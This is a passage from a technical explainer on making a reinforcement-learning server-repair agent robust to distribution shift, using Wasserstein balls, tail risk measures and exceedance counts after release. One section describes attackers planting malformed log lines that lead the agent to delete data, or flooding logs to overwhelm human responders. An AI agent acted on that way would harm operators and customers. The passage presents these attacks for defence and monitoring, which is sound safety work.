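A set of plausible distributions can include unseen failures if it allows probability to move to new outcomes. The Wasserstein distance measures such moves and, in its simplest form, multiplies the amount of probability moved by the distance it moves. A Wasserstein ball contains every distribution within a chosen distance, its radius, of the estimated one.

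Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, compare the two approaches on a move near a cliff. The estimated distribution gives a fall zero probability, and the average reward is 57.5. The worst-case average is −3.4 under a method that only reweights known outcomes. Within a Wasserstein ball of the same radius, the worst case moves 40% of the probability to the fall, and the average is −345.

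They also prove a link to the lower-tail mean for cases with only two outcomes. A reweighting multiplies the estimated probability of a catastrophe, while a Wasserstein ball adds to it. If the estimate is 1%, adding 19 percentage points gives 20%, the same as multiplying by 20. If the estimate is zero, the reweighting leaves it at zero, but the ball raises it to 19%. The designer still has to anticipate the catastrophe, include it in the list of possible outcomes, and assign it a reward and a distance.

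Ganguly and Křetínský make the radius proportional to how unsure the agent is about its surroundings, so its caution fades as it learns. They illustrate this with a bridge that is either benign or hostile. Sprinting earns a total reward of 99 if the bridge is benign, but if it is hostile the agent falls and ends with −1,001. Crawling earns 80 either way. The agent crawls until it is 98.3% sure that the bridge is benign, then sprints.

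An agent that maximises its average reward switches at the same point, so the switch is not evidence of caution. Both switch at 98.3% because that is where −1,001 + 1,100 × (the chance of a benign bridge) equals 80. The ball has no effect on the choice because it allows crawling to end in a fall too, although crawling is safe on both kinds of bridge. This lowers the value of both actions equally above the switching point and for some way below it.

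Coache and Jaimungal (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Distortion Risk Measures*, prove a general result of this kind. Their algorithm works as follows, in terms of rewards:

1. A network estimates the distribution of the reward still to come for each state and action.
2. The algorithm finds the distribution within a Wasserstein ball around this estimate that has the worst value of a chosen risk measure.
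3. The critic learns this worst value.
4. The actor moves towards actions with better worst values.

For the lower-tail mean, the worst distribution in the ball lowers every outcome in the tail by ε/√τ, where ε is the radius. At τ = 0.1 and ε = 1, this reduction of 3.2 lowers the value of the familiar repair from −17.4 to −20.6 and the value of asking from 5 to 1.8, so the agent's choice stays the same. With a constant radius, the robust policy is always identical to the ordinary one. To make this agent more careful about repairs, the designer has to allow a larger radius for repairing than for asking.

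Coache and Jaimungal offer another solution, which fixes the mean and variance of each distribution and lets only its shape vary within the ball. This does change the policy, but it relies on the estimated mean and variance, which are 8 and 0.94² for version 6 of the server software. The worst distribution with that mean and variance has a lower-tail mean of 8 − 3 × 0.94 = 5.2 at τ = 0.1, so the agent would still repair.

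They tested this version on eight simulated stocks, with twelve decisions over six months. As the radius grew, the policy moved towards holding equal amounts of every stock and earned less in the market it had trained on. They suggest choosing the radius by building a test environment that represents the change the designer fears, then using the smallest radius that performs reasonably well there without moving the policy far from its original optimum. The method therefore still depends on the designer anticipating the right kind of change.

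### Changes that the agent causes

A small investor can sell without moving the price. Baruník and colleagues include trading costs, but their policies' trades don't affect the prices in the data. An AI agent, however, often changes the situations it later faces.

Suppose 90% of faults are familiar and 10% are not. If the agent's repairs permanently remove eight ninths of the familiar faults, unfamiliar faults will make up half of its remaining work. A test based on last year's faults would then include too few unfamiliar ones, even if nothing else had changed.

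The safe action can also stop being safe when many copies of an agent choose it at the same time. If a network problem causes faults on a hundred servers, a hundred cautious agents ask for help, and if the engineers on duty can handle only thirty requests, seventy go unanswered. In testing, each agent ran alone, and asking for help reliably earned 5. An operator should therefore test many copies together, and release an agent to a few servers first to see how the mix of faults and the waiting time for help change.

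### Changes that an attacker causes

A low quantile depends on how often bad outcomes happen by chance, but an attacker can cause them deliberately. Suppose a certain malformed line in a log makes the server agent delete data, and the line appears by accident on one night in 100,000. The lower-tail mean at τ = 5% increases the weight on that event by a factor of at most 20, as if the line appeared on one night in 5,000. An attacker who can write to the log can make it appear every night.

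The plain quantile can hide such attacks. If attackers reach 1% of servers and succeed every time, the 10th percentile over all servers barely moves. An operator should therefore report results for attacked runs separately and have testers search for harmful inputs. Limiting permissions is also more reliable here than putting caution in the objective, because an agent without access to the backups can't delete them, whatever its critic estimates.

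Attackers can exploit the agent's caution. They could flood the logs with strange messages to make the critics disagree about every server, so that the agent asks about all of them and the engineers fall behind. Attackers could also make the agent bolder by adding an unrelated bonus, like the one that led it to repair an unfamiliar server.

### Counting bad runs after release

Because none of these methods covers every change, an operator should keep counting outcomes below the critic's estimate after release, as an engineer does in training. Before each run, the system records the critic's 1st percentile for the total reward, and afterwards it records whether the total fell below that forecast. If the forecasts are right, about 100 of 10,000 runs should fall below. The standard deviation of the count is

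√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10,

so the operator should investigate a count outside roughly 80 to 120. A correct critic will produce such a count about 4% of the time, or about twice a year if the operator checks a new set of 10,000 runs every week. (If many rewards tie with the forecast, the operator should count them separately. The runs strictly below it should number no more than about 100, and those at or below it no fewer.)

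The count can be checked before all 10,000 runs are finished. After 1,000, the expected count is 10 and the normal range is about 4 to 16. If the true rate has risen from 1% to 5%, the count will be near 50 by then.

The method comes from banking, where the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, introduced a test of value-at-risk forecasts in 1996. The test counts how many of the past 250 days had a loss larger than the level the bank's model predicted would be exceeded on only 1% of days. A correct model should produce two or three such days. Up to four is acceptable, five to nine can lead to a higher capital requirement, and ten or more leads regulators to presume that the model is wrong. The test is weak with so few days, because a model whose predicted level is exceeded on 2% of days still has about a 44% chance of producing four or fewer. Over 10,000 runs of an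 agent, the same doubling would raise the count from about 100 to 200, which is much easier to detect.

The range of 80 to 120 assumes that runs are independent, but bad runs on the same night often share a cause, such as a faulty update. If runs come in batches of 100 and bad results within a batch have a correlation of only 0.05, the standard deviation rises from 10 to about 24 and the normal range widens to roughly 51 to 149. An operator can estimate this effect from past batches. A hundred bad runs may be normal over a year, but if they all happen on one night, the critic has failed to detect a dangerous situation.

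The total can also be correct because errors cancel out. Suppose 0.5% of 9,000 familiar runs and 5.5% of 1,000 unfamiliar ones fall below the forecast. That makes 45 + 55 = 100 of 10,000 runs, which is the expected 1%, yet the agent is far too bold on unfamiliar servers. The operator should therefore repeat the count for each software version, each type of action and each level of disagreement between critics. Prasad likewise found that adjusting a critic's estimates could make them pass a test but leave them useless for decisions.

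The count also doesn't measure how bad the bad runs were, so the operator should compare their average shortfall with the critic's forecast. Failures much rarer than 1% need a separate limit, because a few more disasters among 10,000 runs would hardly change the count.

### What to do when the count is wrong

A count above the range means that outcomes are worse than the critic expects, and the agent is probably taking risks that its objective should rule out. The operator should respond in this order:

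1. Restrict the agent immediately in the affected group, for example by requiring an engineer's approval for repairs on version 6. If the cause is unclear, the restriction should cover every group.
2. Check for recording errors and for a single event that caused many of the bad runs.
3. Find out what changed, such as the software, the mix of faults, the response time of the engineers or the behaviour of an attacker.
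4. Retrain the critic and the policy with data from the new conditions, using a simulator or supervised repairs where live trials would be dangerous.
5. Test the new policy on runs that played no part in training, then lift the restriction gradually and start a new count.

Lowering τ does not replace these steps, because even τ = 0.001 led to a repair on version 6. Refitting alone is also risky while the agent still has full permissions, because the data for the refit would come from more failures.

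A count below 80 is less urgent but also needs an explanation. Conditions may have improved, in which case the agent is asking for help more often than it needs to. The worst runs may also be crashing before recording a result, which would make the agent look safer as it did more damage.

The operator shouldn't wait for severe failures to accumulate before acting. If a repair destroys a customer's data on a kind of server where the critic assigned that outcome almost zero probability, one case is enough reason to stop repairs on that kind of server until someone knows why it happened.
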